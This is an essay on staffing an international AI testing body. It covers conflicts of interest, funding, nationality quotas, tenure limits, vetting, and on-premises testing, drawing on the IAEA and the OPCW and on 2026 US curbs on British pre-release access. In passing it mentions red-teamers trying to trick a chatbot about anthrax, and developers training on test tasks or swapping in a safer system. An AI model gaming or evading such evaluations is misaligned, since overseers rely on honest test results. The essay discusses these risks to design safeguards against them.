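An AI developer can lend a specialist to the secretariat and keep paying her in salary and shares. She takes no pay cut, and the secretariat gets someone it could not otherwise afford.

Her shares also give her a conflict of interest. Suppose she owns $3 million worth and reports that her employer's new system has failed the break-in test. If the news lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $150,000, slightly more than a P-4 colleague's annual net pay.

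The usual answer is recusal: she takes no part in work on her employer's systems. This works well in a field with hundreds of companies, but frontier AI has perhaps five to ten. She has an interest in lenient tests for her employer and strict ones for its competitors, and if she avoids all of their systems, she has little left to test. She could still build testing tools or train colleagues, as long as someone else sets the thresholds and judges the results.

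Some people would limit the number of experts with industry ties rather than exclude them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended no more than three such experts in each of the panel's working groups, with a separate council through which companies could advise. Such a limit makes sense for a group that discusses evidence, but it would be less reassuring in a testing team, where one person may run the decisive test.

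*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties about the EU's panel of AI experts, makes a more radical objection. It argues that AI providers have invested so heavily in think tanks and universities that the European Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest by watching for them. It also warns that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. For example, a company might lend an expert in good faith, receive a bad test result, and then ask a judge to annul it because a competitor's employee took part.

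If university researchers also count as having a conflict of interest, there may be hardly anyone left to hire. A professor whose laboratory once accepted free computing time from a developer has a much weaker conflict than an employee who owns shares, so a sensible rule would treat them differently.

Company ties can damage trust even when nobody has behaved badly. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, sits on the UN's scientific panel. When asked in September about warnings such as Coxon's, she replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, made a similar point at the same event, so there is no reason to think Barral was merely defending her employer. But listeners who know where she works will wonder whether she was, and their doubts will grow if she ever says that a Google model is safe.

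### Money from donors

A foundation or a friendly government could close the pay gap without changing members' contributions. It might finance 30 posts outside the regular budget, or pay a supplement to every tester.

The UN's scientific panel already receives donations from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel for not publishing the amounts, the conditions or any declarations of its members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture, but that naming donors was different from managing their influence. Dignum served on the UN body that first recommended the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to it.

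In September the criticism became more specific when an investigation by the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel had assessed. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). A conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgement more carefully, not proof that anyone has distorted it. Still, the panel's main asset is its independence, so acknowledging the ties after a press investigation is much worse for it than publishing them at the start would have been.

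The United Nations requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It has had less guidance on what to do after a member discloses one. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the resolution creating the panel did not specify how to set its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, all member states jointly decide the conflict-of-interest rules.

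Other bodies differ mainly in who can see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable public database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They favour itemised public declarations for the AI panel and a committee that can tell members to stand aside. A small state should also prefer publication, because it could then see whether a tester owns shares in the company she tested, even though it can't judge the science.

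Disclosure works only if the declarations are complete. UN Watch (2026), a campaign group strongly critical of the UN, compared the disclosures of UN human rights experts with tax filings and grant records. It counted about $88 million in outside support, including $11.8 million that the experts had not disclosed. The total includes estimates for help in kind, and the group has a political quarrel with many of the experts it names, so its figures need independent checking. But the UN pays neither these experts nor the AI panel's members for their work, which leaves both groups dependent on other sources of support.

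Donated money can also run out. A foundation may pay for 30 testers for three years and then lose interest. If each tester costs $1 million, the secretariat would then have to find $30 million or dismiss them. It would be safer to use compulsory contributions to pay the people who judge AI systems, and to spend donations on equipment or training courses.

If donors pay for staff, Tucker and colleagues' proposal for funding the panel would also suit a secretariat. Contributions would go into a common fund, so nobody could match a donor's money to a particular finding. But donors may give less when they can't choose what they pay for. The foundation that gives the most may also have the closest ties to a developer, and a common fund would not remove its influence if it supplied half the money.

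A compulsory fee on developers would be more dependable than donations. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees that drug companies pay. If ten developers split the staff's $60 million annual cost equally, each would pay $6 million a year. No company could withdraw its money after a bad result or choose which tests to finance. The secretariat would still depend on money from the industry as a whole, and governments would have to set the fee by law. The governments with the most developers at home are the least likely to agree to it.

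## Choosing staff by merit, nationality and length of contract

Even when a secretariat can afford good testers, governments rarely leave the choice among them entirely to its recruiters. They want their own nationals on the staff, and some want to limit how long anyone stays. The likely model for an AI body's staffing rules is Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty.

Article VII makes the "highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in recruitment. Subject to that, the IAEA must take into account its members' contributions and the importance of hiring from as many parts of the world as possible. The article also requires that the "permanent staff shall be kept to a minimum", which could mean a small staff or one with few permanent contracts. An IAEA working paper with draft staff regulations includes the same principle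 and allows the Director General to appoint people either directly or on secondment, so some staff were probably expected to be on loan.

### Competence first, nationality second

Suppose two engineers apply to run the network break-in test. One is British and has tested a dozen frontier AI systems, while the other is Kenyan and has tested two. If the British engineer is clearly better, a body with the IAEA's rule must choose her. If the interviewers can't decide between them and the staff includes few Kenyans, the Kenyan should get the post. Interviewers can seldom rank candidates precisely, so nationality can matter a good deal even when it officially comes second.

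The table below shows how many professionals from seven countries the IAEA employed in June 2025, and how many it would employ if it allocated posts strictly in proportion to each country's budget contributions. The second column uses the UN's budget shares for 2025–2027, because the IAEA has to base its own scale of contributions on the same principles.

| Nationality | IAEA professionals | Number if posts followed UN budget shares |
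|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 250 |
| China | 39 | 227 |
| Japan | 21 | 79 |
| Germany | 29 | 65 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 45 |
| France | 69 | 44 |
| Russia | 44 | 24 |

France, Britain and Russia have more nationals on the staff than their contributions would suggest, probably in part because they have many nuclear specialists. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States has many too.

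The IAEA reports much smaller gaps than those in the table. It compares each region's staff with the region's share of contributions, and finds that the Far East is 52 people short and North America 31. By the table's method, the United States alone would be 152 short. The IAEA's formula must leave out many posts or give money less weight, but its staffing report does not explain which. An AI body should publish its formula before it hires anyone, because afterwards each government will know which version favours its own nationals.

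Only 108 of the IAEA's 180 members have a national in a regular professional post. Norway, whose prime minister compared the proposed AI institution to the IAEA, has one, and Barbados has none. A Barbadian inspector would not represent Barbados, so this matters less than it may seem. But her government could hire her when she left, and her ability to read an inspection report may be more useful to a small state than any of her work in Vienna.

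The IAEA has been trying to hire more people from countries that have few or no nationals on its staff. In the two years to June 2025, people from these countries submitted 16% of the 50,528 applications. The Secretariat recommended 131 of these applicants and offered posts to 41% of those, or about 54 people, up from about 23 in the previous two years. Applicants from these countries were roughly twice as likely to be offered a post as the average applicant was to be appointed, though the comparison is loose because some people decline offers. Nationality may have decided some close cases, or the IAEA's publicity may have attracted better applicants.

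Recruitment publicity reaches some countries more than others. The IAEA sent recruitment missions to 15 member states, none of them in Africa or Latin America, and the host state usually invited the mission and paid for it. About 90% of applications from developing countries came from 44 of the 122 developing members. An AI body that wanted testers from the other 78 would have to pay for recruitment there itself.

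A clear target can quickly change the makeup of a staff. The IAEA's Director General set a goal of equal numbers of men and women among professional staff, and 148 of the 175 people appointed in those two years were women. The agency has now passed that goal. The share of professionals from developing countries rose only from 32.4% to 34.9%.

### Sharing out 150 AI posts

For an AI body, the gap between the countries that pay and the countries that have the experts would be different. MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI research, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these researchers, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. MacroPolo used first degrees as a guide to where they came from, and 47% had taken theirs in China and 18% in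 the United States.

The table applies these shares, and the UN's budget shares, to a secretariat with 150 technical posts.

| | By budget contribution | By where researchers work | By where they took their first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 63 | 27 |
| China | 30 | 42 | 71 |
| All other countries | 87 | 45 | 52 |

The other countries would get 87 posts for their money but have enough talent to fill only about 50. The United States would get too few posts if talent is counted by where researchers work, but slightly too many if it is counted by where they come from, because many of its AI researchers came from abroad. A nationality rule goes by citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who has worked in California for ten years would fill one of China's posts. China might not regard her as the kind of person it was paying for, and the United States might not want her to inspect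 its developers.

These figures are four years old, and China's share has probably grown. They also make a nationality rule look more damaging to competence than it would be. NeurIPS accepted more than 2,600 papers in 2022, most of them by several authors, so even 30% of the authors would be well over a thousand people. A secretariat that needed 87 good researchers from outside the United States and China could find them.

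People who have tested frontier AI systems are much scarcer. MacroPolo's figures for the top 2% of researchers are perhaps a better guide to where they are. It found 57% of this group working in the United States, 12% in China and 8% in Britain. If the 150 posts were distributed in the same proportions, these three countries would get 86, 18 and 12, leaving 34 for about 190 others. If the posts followed budget contributions instead, the other countries would get 81, and the secretariat might have to fill many of them with people who had never tested a frontier system.

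A compromise is possible because the tasks differ. A tester's nationality does not affect how well she does the network break-in test, but testing whether a system's safeguards hold in Swahili requires someone who speaks the language, and the best candidates are likely to come from East Africa. If 40 of the 150 posts covered local languages and conditions, hiring for skill alone would spread those posts among many nationalities. The secretariat could then fill the break-in posts with much less regard to nationality.

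With 150 posts, the secretariat could not hire one person from each UN member, so regional targets would be better than national ones. A small state might also care more about who is on a particular team than about totals across the secretariat. A rule against single-country test teams would impose little burden, and a tester who wanted to be lenient with a developer from her own country would have to do so in front of a foreign colleague.

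The founding treaty should let the secretariat hire from any country, including those that have not joined. If neither the United States nor China were a member and the body hired only its members' nationals, it would exclude about 65% of the top fifth of AI researchers in MacroPolo's data, using country of first degree as a proxy for nationality. Governments that pay may object to giving posts to nationals of countries that don't, but they need the testers more than they need posts for their own nationals.

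### The seven-year limit

The IAEA's rotation policy normally limits professionals to seven years, but the agency does not apply it very strictly. About 11% of the staff have been leaving each year, which corresponds to an average stay of about nine years. If everyone left within seven years, at least 14% would leave each year on average. In June 2025 only 83 of the 1,136 professionals were on a final contract, and 277 were due to reach retirement age within seven years.

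The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has been stricter. Its inspectors check that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. An OPCW decision (2003) traces the seven-year limit on tenure to a 1999 staff regulation, which calls the OPCW a "non-career organisation". The limit covers nearly all professionals except language staff, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). Support staff may stay longer.

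In *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (CWC Review Conference Report, 2023), the observer Richard Guthrie writes that the seven-year limit has made certain skills harder to keep. The OPCW Secretariat's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) projected that about 80% of the staff subject to the limit who were in post in January 2021 would be gone by the end of 2023. The limit alone should remove about 43% in three years. Resignations, which had risen during the pandemic, explain much of the difference. The Secretariat called the turnover alarming and said it eroded the organisation's capability. It was asking for a looser rule at the time, so it had a reason to stress the damage, and it did not describe any inspection that went wrong because someone had left.

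The Secretariat described many attempts to retain staff knowledge. Staff hold sessions before they leave to pass on what they know to colleagues. By October 2022 the inspectors had held 12 such sessions, covering more than 160 specific questions. Fourteen junior staff had experienced inspectors as mentors. The division that checks states' declarations put its past correspondence with governments into a searchable database of more than 560 entries. These figures measure effort rather than results, since nobody seems to have tested whether new inspectors with a database do as well as experienced inspectors without one.

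Member states have repeatedly made exceptions to the limit. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy*, a decision of December 2006, let the Director-General extend contracts beyond seven years until April 2012, as a "one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The OPCW (2011) changed the terms of this exception shortly before it expired but kept the "one-time measure" wording. The OPCW (2022) adopted a separate decision on rehiring inspectors, citing the need to maintain expertise on chemical weapons.

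The current exceptions are small. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) allowed one-year extensions for up to ten people at a time, with a maximum of three each. Some delegations blocked a proposal to rehire former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. A returning inspector takes a post that might otherwise have gone to someone from a country with nobody on the staff. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) accepted rehiring for up to 20 people at a time, once each and normally after a three-year break. Together, the two exceptions cover at most 30 people at a time, out of total personnel of more than 500 (OPCW, 2026).

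### Whether turnover helps in AI

A time limit on service suits the OPCW poorly. States have now destroyed the stockpiles they declared, so fewer people anywhere have handled chemical weapons, and an inspector who leaves is hard to replace. By contrast, knowledge of frontier AI is growing quickly outside any secretariat. Long-serving testers could keep up through their work, but only if developers gave the secretariat good access to new systems. Otherwise, newcomers would be its main source of fresh knowledge.

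*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA, the OPCW and three other security arrangements. It concludes that rapid technical change makes strong expertise inside the governing body important, partly so that the body can track breakthroughs and anticipate risks. This could support either hiring new people often or keeping good people and retraining them, and the better choice probably depends on the job.

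Skill at getting round a system's safeguards goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing them, but other knowledge stays useful for much longer. Someone who questioned a developer in 2027 may remember in 2032 that it promised to fix a weakness and didn't. An experienced tester also knows how a test can go wrong without anyone noticing, such as when a faulty connection makes a system fail and the result looks like good behaviour. The people who inspect developers, keep records and judge whether a test was sound should therefore be able to stay longer than those who run the latest attacks.

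If a new body hired 150 people in its first two years and gave them all seven-year limits, most of them would have to leave in years eight and nine. The simplest remedy is to vary the length of the first contracts, some for three years, some for five and some for seven. After that, about 21 people a year would leave under a seven-year limit.

Turnover can also help national expertise. A Kenyan who leaves the secretariat after seven years could run a testing group in Nairobi, and her post would open to someone from another country. But she could just as easily join a developer in San Francisco when her time limit is up, and the company would then benefit from the secretariat's training. Kenya could make her return more likely by promising her a job before she leaves for the secretariat, an arrangement close to a secondment.

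### Whether secondees are less loyal

An employee of the secretariat seems safer than a secondee, who may try to please her home employer even if it never instructs her.

Most of the research on this subject concerns the European Commission, which has permanent officials and also borrows experts from member states. For *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former secondees, and found that their behaviour reflected a mixture of loyalties to their department, their profession and the Commission. Much of this effect disappeared after the secondees went home. The findings are reassuring about the period of the loan, though people may not admit to a researcher, or even notice, that they favour their own government.

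Permanent officials also bring loyalties with them. Liesbet Hooghe's *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005) used two surveys of the Commission's top permanent officials, from 1996 and 2002, to examine whether working there had made them favour strong common European institutions. Support for such institutions was fairly high, but the officials' earlier experience in their own countries explained more of it than their time at the Commission did. Permanent employment therefore changes officials' views less than its supporters might hope.

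Neither study measured whether anyone distorted a technical result, and Commission officials mostly work on policy. A tester has less room to act on her own opinions than a policy official, but one lenient judgement by her may matter more.

The risk is greater when a government can punish a secondee. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on a fixed-term UN contract, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract expire at the end of that year, saying he was on secondment from the Soviet government. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and the International Court of Justice did not overturn the tribunal's judgment. A secondee in this position knows that her government can end her career both at home and abroad. An AI body could reduce the risk by promising to consider any secondee for a regular post if her home employer withdrew her, even without that employer's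 consent.

Secondees from national AI institutes would still be useful, because they know recent systems and take what they learn back to their institutes. They should work in teams with employees from other countries, and the employees should interpret the results, as IAEA staff do when national laboratories analyse samples.

A body with 150 posts might give 40 long-term contracts to inspectors, record-keepers and experts on test methods, 90 contracts with a seven-year limit to other testers, and 20 two-year posts to secondees. If the long-term staff stayed for 15 years on average and everyone else served a full term, the secretariat would have to replace about 26 people a year. Ten of them would be secondees, although secondees would hold only 20 of the posts. If the secretariat instead gave secondees 60 posts, taking the extra 40 from the seven-year group, it would have to replace about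 40 people a year. About 60% of the original staff would leave within three years, compared with about 44% under the first plan and the 80% that alarmed the OPCW.

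## Vetting staff and protecting secrets

Suppose the secretariat assigns a Chinese engineer to run the network break-in test on a system that an American developer has not yet released. The developer and the US government will want to know whether she can keep secrets. Governments normally settle this with a security clearance, which allows a person to see classified information after passing checks. But an engineer who needs a government's approval to do her job is less independent of that government, and independence is one of the main reasons to have international staff. China would have the same doubts about an American engineer examining an unreleased system in Hangzhou.

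### Why independence and clearance conflict

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute closely resembles the UN Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments. It bars everyone who works for the agency, including the Director General, from taking instructions from "any source external to the Agency". It also forbids them to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work, and commits member states not to try to influence them.

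The word "external" allows states to act together. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026), points out that the Director General works under the authority of the Board of Governors and that member states give him instructions. They do so jointly, through the Board, and no single member can direct an inspector.

A clearance would give a single member some of that power. The government asks a candidate about her relatives, debts and foreign contacts, checks her answers against police and intelligence files, and may interview people who know her. It can usually refuse a clearance without explaining much, and can withdraw one later. If the secretariat employed only people with clearances, a government could end a tester's career by withdrawing hers. A tester who knew which findings the government disliked could feel pressure to avoid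 them, even if it never sent her an instruction.

Only governments have the records and legal powers to make these checks, and each knows most about its own citizens. A Chinese clearance would show that China trusts the engineer, but the American developer wants to know whether it can trust the engineer with its own secrets.

### What an AI tester might see

How much vetting a tester needs depends on what she sees, and some of the most valuable secrets are ones she can do without.

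| Material | Whom a leak would harm | Whether the break-in test requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system | The developer, and anyone attacked by people who run the copied system without safeguards | No |
| Access to an unreleased system, and knowledge of what it can do | The developer, whose competitors and investors could act on the news | Yes |
| Ways round the system's safeguards | The public, until the developer fixes them | Only if the test covers safeguards |
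| Flaws the system finds in real software | Banks, ministries and others that use the software | Sometimes |
| Answers about biological or chemical weapons | Possible victims anywhere | No |
| The secretariat's own test tasks | All members, because a developer could train its system to pass | Yes |

A tester can usually send instructions to a system while it runs on the developer's computers, so she doesn't need a copy of the weights. Researchers who study a system's inner workings need much closer access, but the secretariat could leave most of that work to others.

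Working instructions for a weapon stay dangerous for decades, whereas stolen model weights lose much of their value within a year or two, as better systems appear. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI, the British institute, trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. If they succeed, they have produced text that they want to keep from the public. The secretariat should therefore keep as few such answers as possible. It could record that the system gave a usable answer, have a second specialist confirm it, and then delete the text. The IAEA did something similar in 2004, when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. The agency sealed the warhead drawings and they went to the United States, so they never entered the files in Vienna.

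### Five cases from other organisations

In January 1953, President Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of every American who worked for the UN or applied for a job there. A Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury had already been looking for communists among the UN's American staff, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie had dismissed staff who refused to answer questions. FBI agents took fingerprints and questioned people inside UN headquarters until Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, made them leave in November.

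Twenty-one of the dismissed staff appealed to the UN's staff tribunal, which found for 11 of them. Many in Congress did not want the UN to pay the compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honour the awards. The checks continued for three more decades. A federal appeals court held in 1984 that they violated the right to free speech, another court ruled against them in 1986, and the government then ended them. The checks had examined people's politics more than their ability to keep secrets. Clearances for AI staff could also become political tests if a government refused to clear researchers who had called for a pause in AI development.

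The most damaging case concerns Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Special Commission searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, with inspectors borrowed mostly from governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and US officials confirmed much of the story. Some of the eavesdropping had started as a way to find hidden weapons, so it was hard to separate inspection from spying. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying, which it had often used as an excuse to obstruct them.

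The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and the commission never went back. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a body whose staff had to be UN employees under Article 100. The new body's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into wireless networks. They had parked beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, which was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England and an attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Netherlands expelled the men the same day and made the case public in October. Russia denied that they were spying. The men also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the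 OPCW, so a body that sends work to national laboratories has to worry about their security as well as its own.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, after Western governments had criticised it at the Board of Governors. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran, including experts on uranium enrichment. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed this. Iran did not reverse the decision, and more than a year later it had offered only to consider four other experienced inspectors.

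CERN's Council let the cooperation agreement with Russia end on 30 November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Protecting secrets had little to do with the decision, since the laboratory publishes nearly everything. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, but Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay. Excluding people by employer rather than by nationality was kinder to individuals and easier to defend in a body that hires on merit.

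Governments caused the trouble in all five cases. Better background checks on individual staff might have helped in Iraq, but would have made no difference in the other four. These cases don't justify skipping the checks, because successful spies in international secretariats usually go undetected and so don't appear in the historical record.

### Clearance by the home state or by allies

The simplest rule would have each government clear its own nationals. If each investigation cost $6,000, the secretariat would pay $900,000 once to vet 150 people, compared with at least $30 million a year for the staff. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. A top secret clearance in the United States can take most of a year, and a good tester will have other offers before it arrives. The rule would also let each government decide which of its citizens could apply, as the United States tried to do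 in 1953.

This method fails for the Chinese engineer. China would clear her, but the US government would regard the clearance as worthless or even as a reason for suspicion. China would think the same of an American tester's US clearance.

Mutual recognition solves the problem among allies. Each NATO member vets its own citizens to a common standard, and the other members accept the result. The EU does much the same for its officials. A Portuguese official in Brussels who needs to read documents marked confidential or higher gets her clearance from Portugal, and the other member states rely on it.

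Vetting can fail even among allies. Herman Simm, who ran the office protecting NATO secrets in Estonia's defence ministry, passed them to Russia until his arrest in 2008. NATO carried on because its members had strong reasons to keep sharing secrets, but the United States and China have no comparable reason. A secretariat that relied on mutual recognition of vetting would have to leave one of them out, and so would lose the rival with the best reason to look for errors in its tests.

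The US government could also do its own vetting of the Chinese engineer. She would have to give a foreign government details of her family in China, and her own government might well treat that as disloyal. Few people would agree to this for a job at the UN.

### The secretariat's own checks

An international body can confirm degrees and past jobs, call referees, ask for a police certificate and examine a candidate's finances. A five-person unit to do this might cost about $1 million a year. It would be better than a government at finding one kind of conflict of interest, shares in an AI developer, because candidates would have to declare them to the secretariat anyway.

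It would be much worse at finding spies. In 2022 the International Criminal Court in The Hague accepted an intern who claimed to be a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira and had a master's degree from an American university. He was Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer. His degree was real, so checking it would not have exposed him. Dutch intelligence identified him, and the Netherlands sent him back to Brazil before he could start.

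The Americans would worry that China's government might put pressure on the Chinese engineer or her parents, even though her identity is unlikely to be in question. Nobody who vouches for her can rule that out. China's National Intelligence Law requires its citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, regardless of her contract with the secretariat. If the engineer were American, China would remember that the United States used an inspection body in Iraq to gather intelligence, without needing such a law.

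### The right to refuse an inspector

States that accept inspections often keep the right to reject individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Director General gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. It can withdraw its approval later, as Iran did. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

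Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accepts an inspector unless it objects in writing within 30 days. It can still object to her later, but not for an inspection it has already been told about. This stops a state from removing an expert at the last minute because she is likely to find something.

In the case of the two engineers, the United States and China would each refuse the other's national. The secretariat could cope if each government refused only the other's nationals. If it allocated posts in proportion to budget contributions, about 30 of its 150 testers would be Chinese and 33 American, leaving 120 available for American developers and 117 for Chinese ones. If it hired according to where the top 2% of AI researchers work, 86 of the 150 might be American, and China's refusal would leave only 64 for Chinese developers. China might also refuse British and Japanese testers.

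A founding treaty could cap the share of testers that any member may refuse. A 20% cap would let the United States turn away all 30 Chinese testers but nobody else. A 10% cap would force it to admit some of them, and it might then decide not to join. The higher cap is probably better, because it would still stop a state from removing the most capable inspectors of every nationality, which was the main harm in Iran. Only states should have the right to refuse testers, because a developer with that right would choose the testers who found least.

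### Secrecy rules and penalties

The OPCW has detailed written rules for protecting confidential information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality, staff can see such information only if they need it for their work. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for their employment and five years afterwards. The Secretariat must notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country's activities. The OPCW makes the clearance decision itself, so no government has to approve the employee.

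If someone breaks the rules, the Director-General must impose disciplinary measures, and in serious cases may waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. A commission handles disputes about breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. But the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. An AI developer that lost its model weights through a tester could sue only the tester, so developers would probably contest this clause.

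In 2019, someone leaked an internal assessment of the Douma attack, and the OPCW had to apply its secrecy rules. An investigation found that two former inspectors had breached their secrecy obligations. Both had already left, so the OPCW could no longer dismiss them. Their supporters said they were exposing the suppression of a dissenting view, but the OPCW denied suppressing it. An AI tester who believes her managers have softened a bad result would face the same rules. She needs someone inside the organisation to complain to, such as an inspector who reports directly to the governing board, or she may go to a newspaper.

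Penalties would protect an American developer against an employee who was careless or sold secrets for money. They would do much less if a Chinese engineer gave the developer's secrets to her own government and went home. China would be unlikely to prosecute her, just as the United States would be unlikely to prosecute an American who had helped its intelligence services.

### Testing at the developer's premises

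The remaining method relies less on trusting the tester, because the secrets stay where they are. The IAEA's standard agreement already lets a state show inspectors especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending the documents to Vienna, as long as inspectors can come back and look again.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further with a procedure called managed access. During a surprise inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. Inspectors may pick rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and in exceptional cases only one inspector may enter a particular area.

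For the break-in test, a team would bring the test networks to the developer's office on its own equipment. The developer would connect the unreleased system through a single link that carried instructions and answers but could not carry the weights. Testers would leave phones and storage devices outside, and the developer would record what they typed. The testers would take home only a report that both sides had checked for secrets. The developer should be able to remove trade secrets from the report but not test scores.

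The tests would need only a small share of the staff. If ten developers each released four systems a year, and each test required four people for three weeks, the tests would take 480 person-weeks a year, or about 11 people working full time.

The main drawback is that the developer learns how the test works. It could record the tasks and train its next system on them, so the secretariat would need a large stock of tasks and would have to retire some after each visit. The developer might also connect a safer system than the one it planned to release. The team could detect this by repeating part of the test on the released version and comparing the scores.

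A stricter version would hide the system even from the people testing it. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from nuclear warheads behind a barrier and show inspectors only a green or a red light. They built demonstration models, but the two governments never put them into use. For AI, the secretariat would bring a sealed program that ran the break-in test on the developer's computers and reported only how many networks the system had entered. Each side would have to trust a machine it could not fully examine, and the secretariat could not tell from the score alone whether the test had gone wrong.

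Of these methods, only testing on the premises would give the Chinese engineer a realistic chance of contributing to the American test. Even if she were not allowed into the room, she could design the tasks in advance, have a Brazilian colleague run them in San Francisco, and examine the scores afterwards. An American could do the same for a test in Hangzhou. Each government would then know that one of its own nationals had checked the method, though neither engineer could be sure that the colleague running the test had noticed everything she would have.

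The reverse case may also be easier because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. Once the weights are public, an American tester can examine the model in her own office. Secrecy is then a problem only before release, although testing after release comes too late to stop the model from being released.

### The American block on British testers

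All these methods assume that the developer's home government will let outsiders in. Events in 2026 suggest that the United States might not admit even close allies.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that an executive order in early June set up a voluntary system in which the US government sees certain new models before any other "trusted partner", and that the threshold for which models count is classified. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company took both models offline for everyone. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

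The government relaxed the ban within three weeks. It first let a short list of American companies and their foreign staff use one of the models, according to NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, with a scheme for verifying users' nationality. Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved organisations based in the US.

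Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without AISI testing it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). However, AISI was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to make US systems secure before partners saw the models. The request was not a legal order, but AISI could do little about it.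 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, that the United States had reversed the policy. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the first-hand British account in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

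"Retain" suggests that Britain never lost access, but newspapers said it had. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, so its terms are unclear. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the reversal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

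Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). If he is right, an international secretariat with Chinese and Russian employees is very unlikely to see unreleased American systems.

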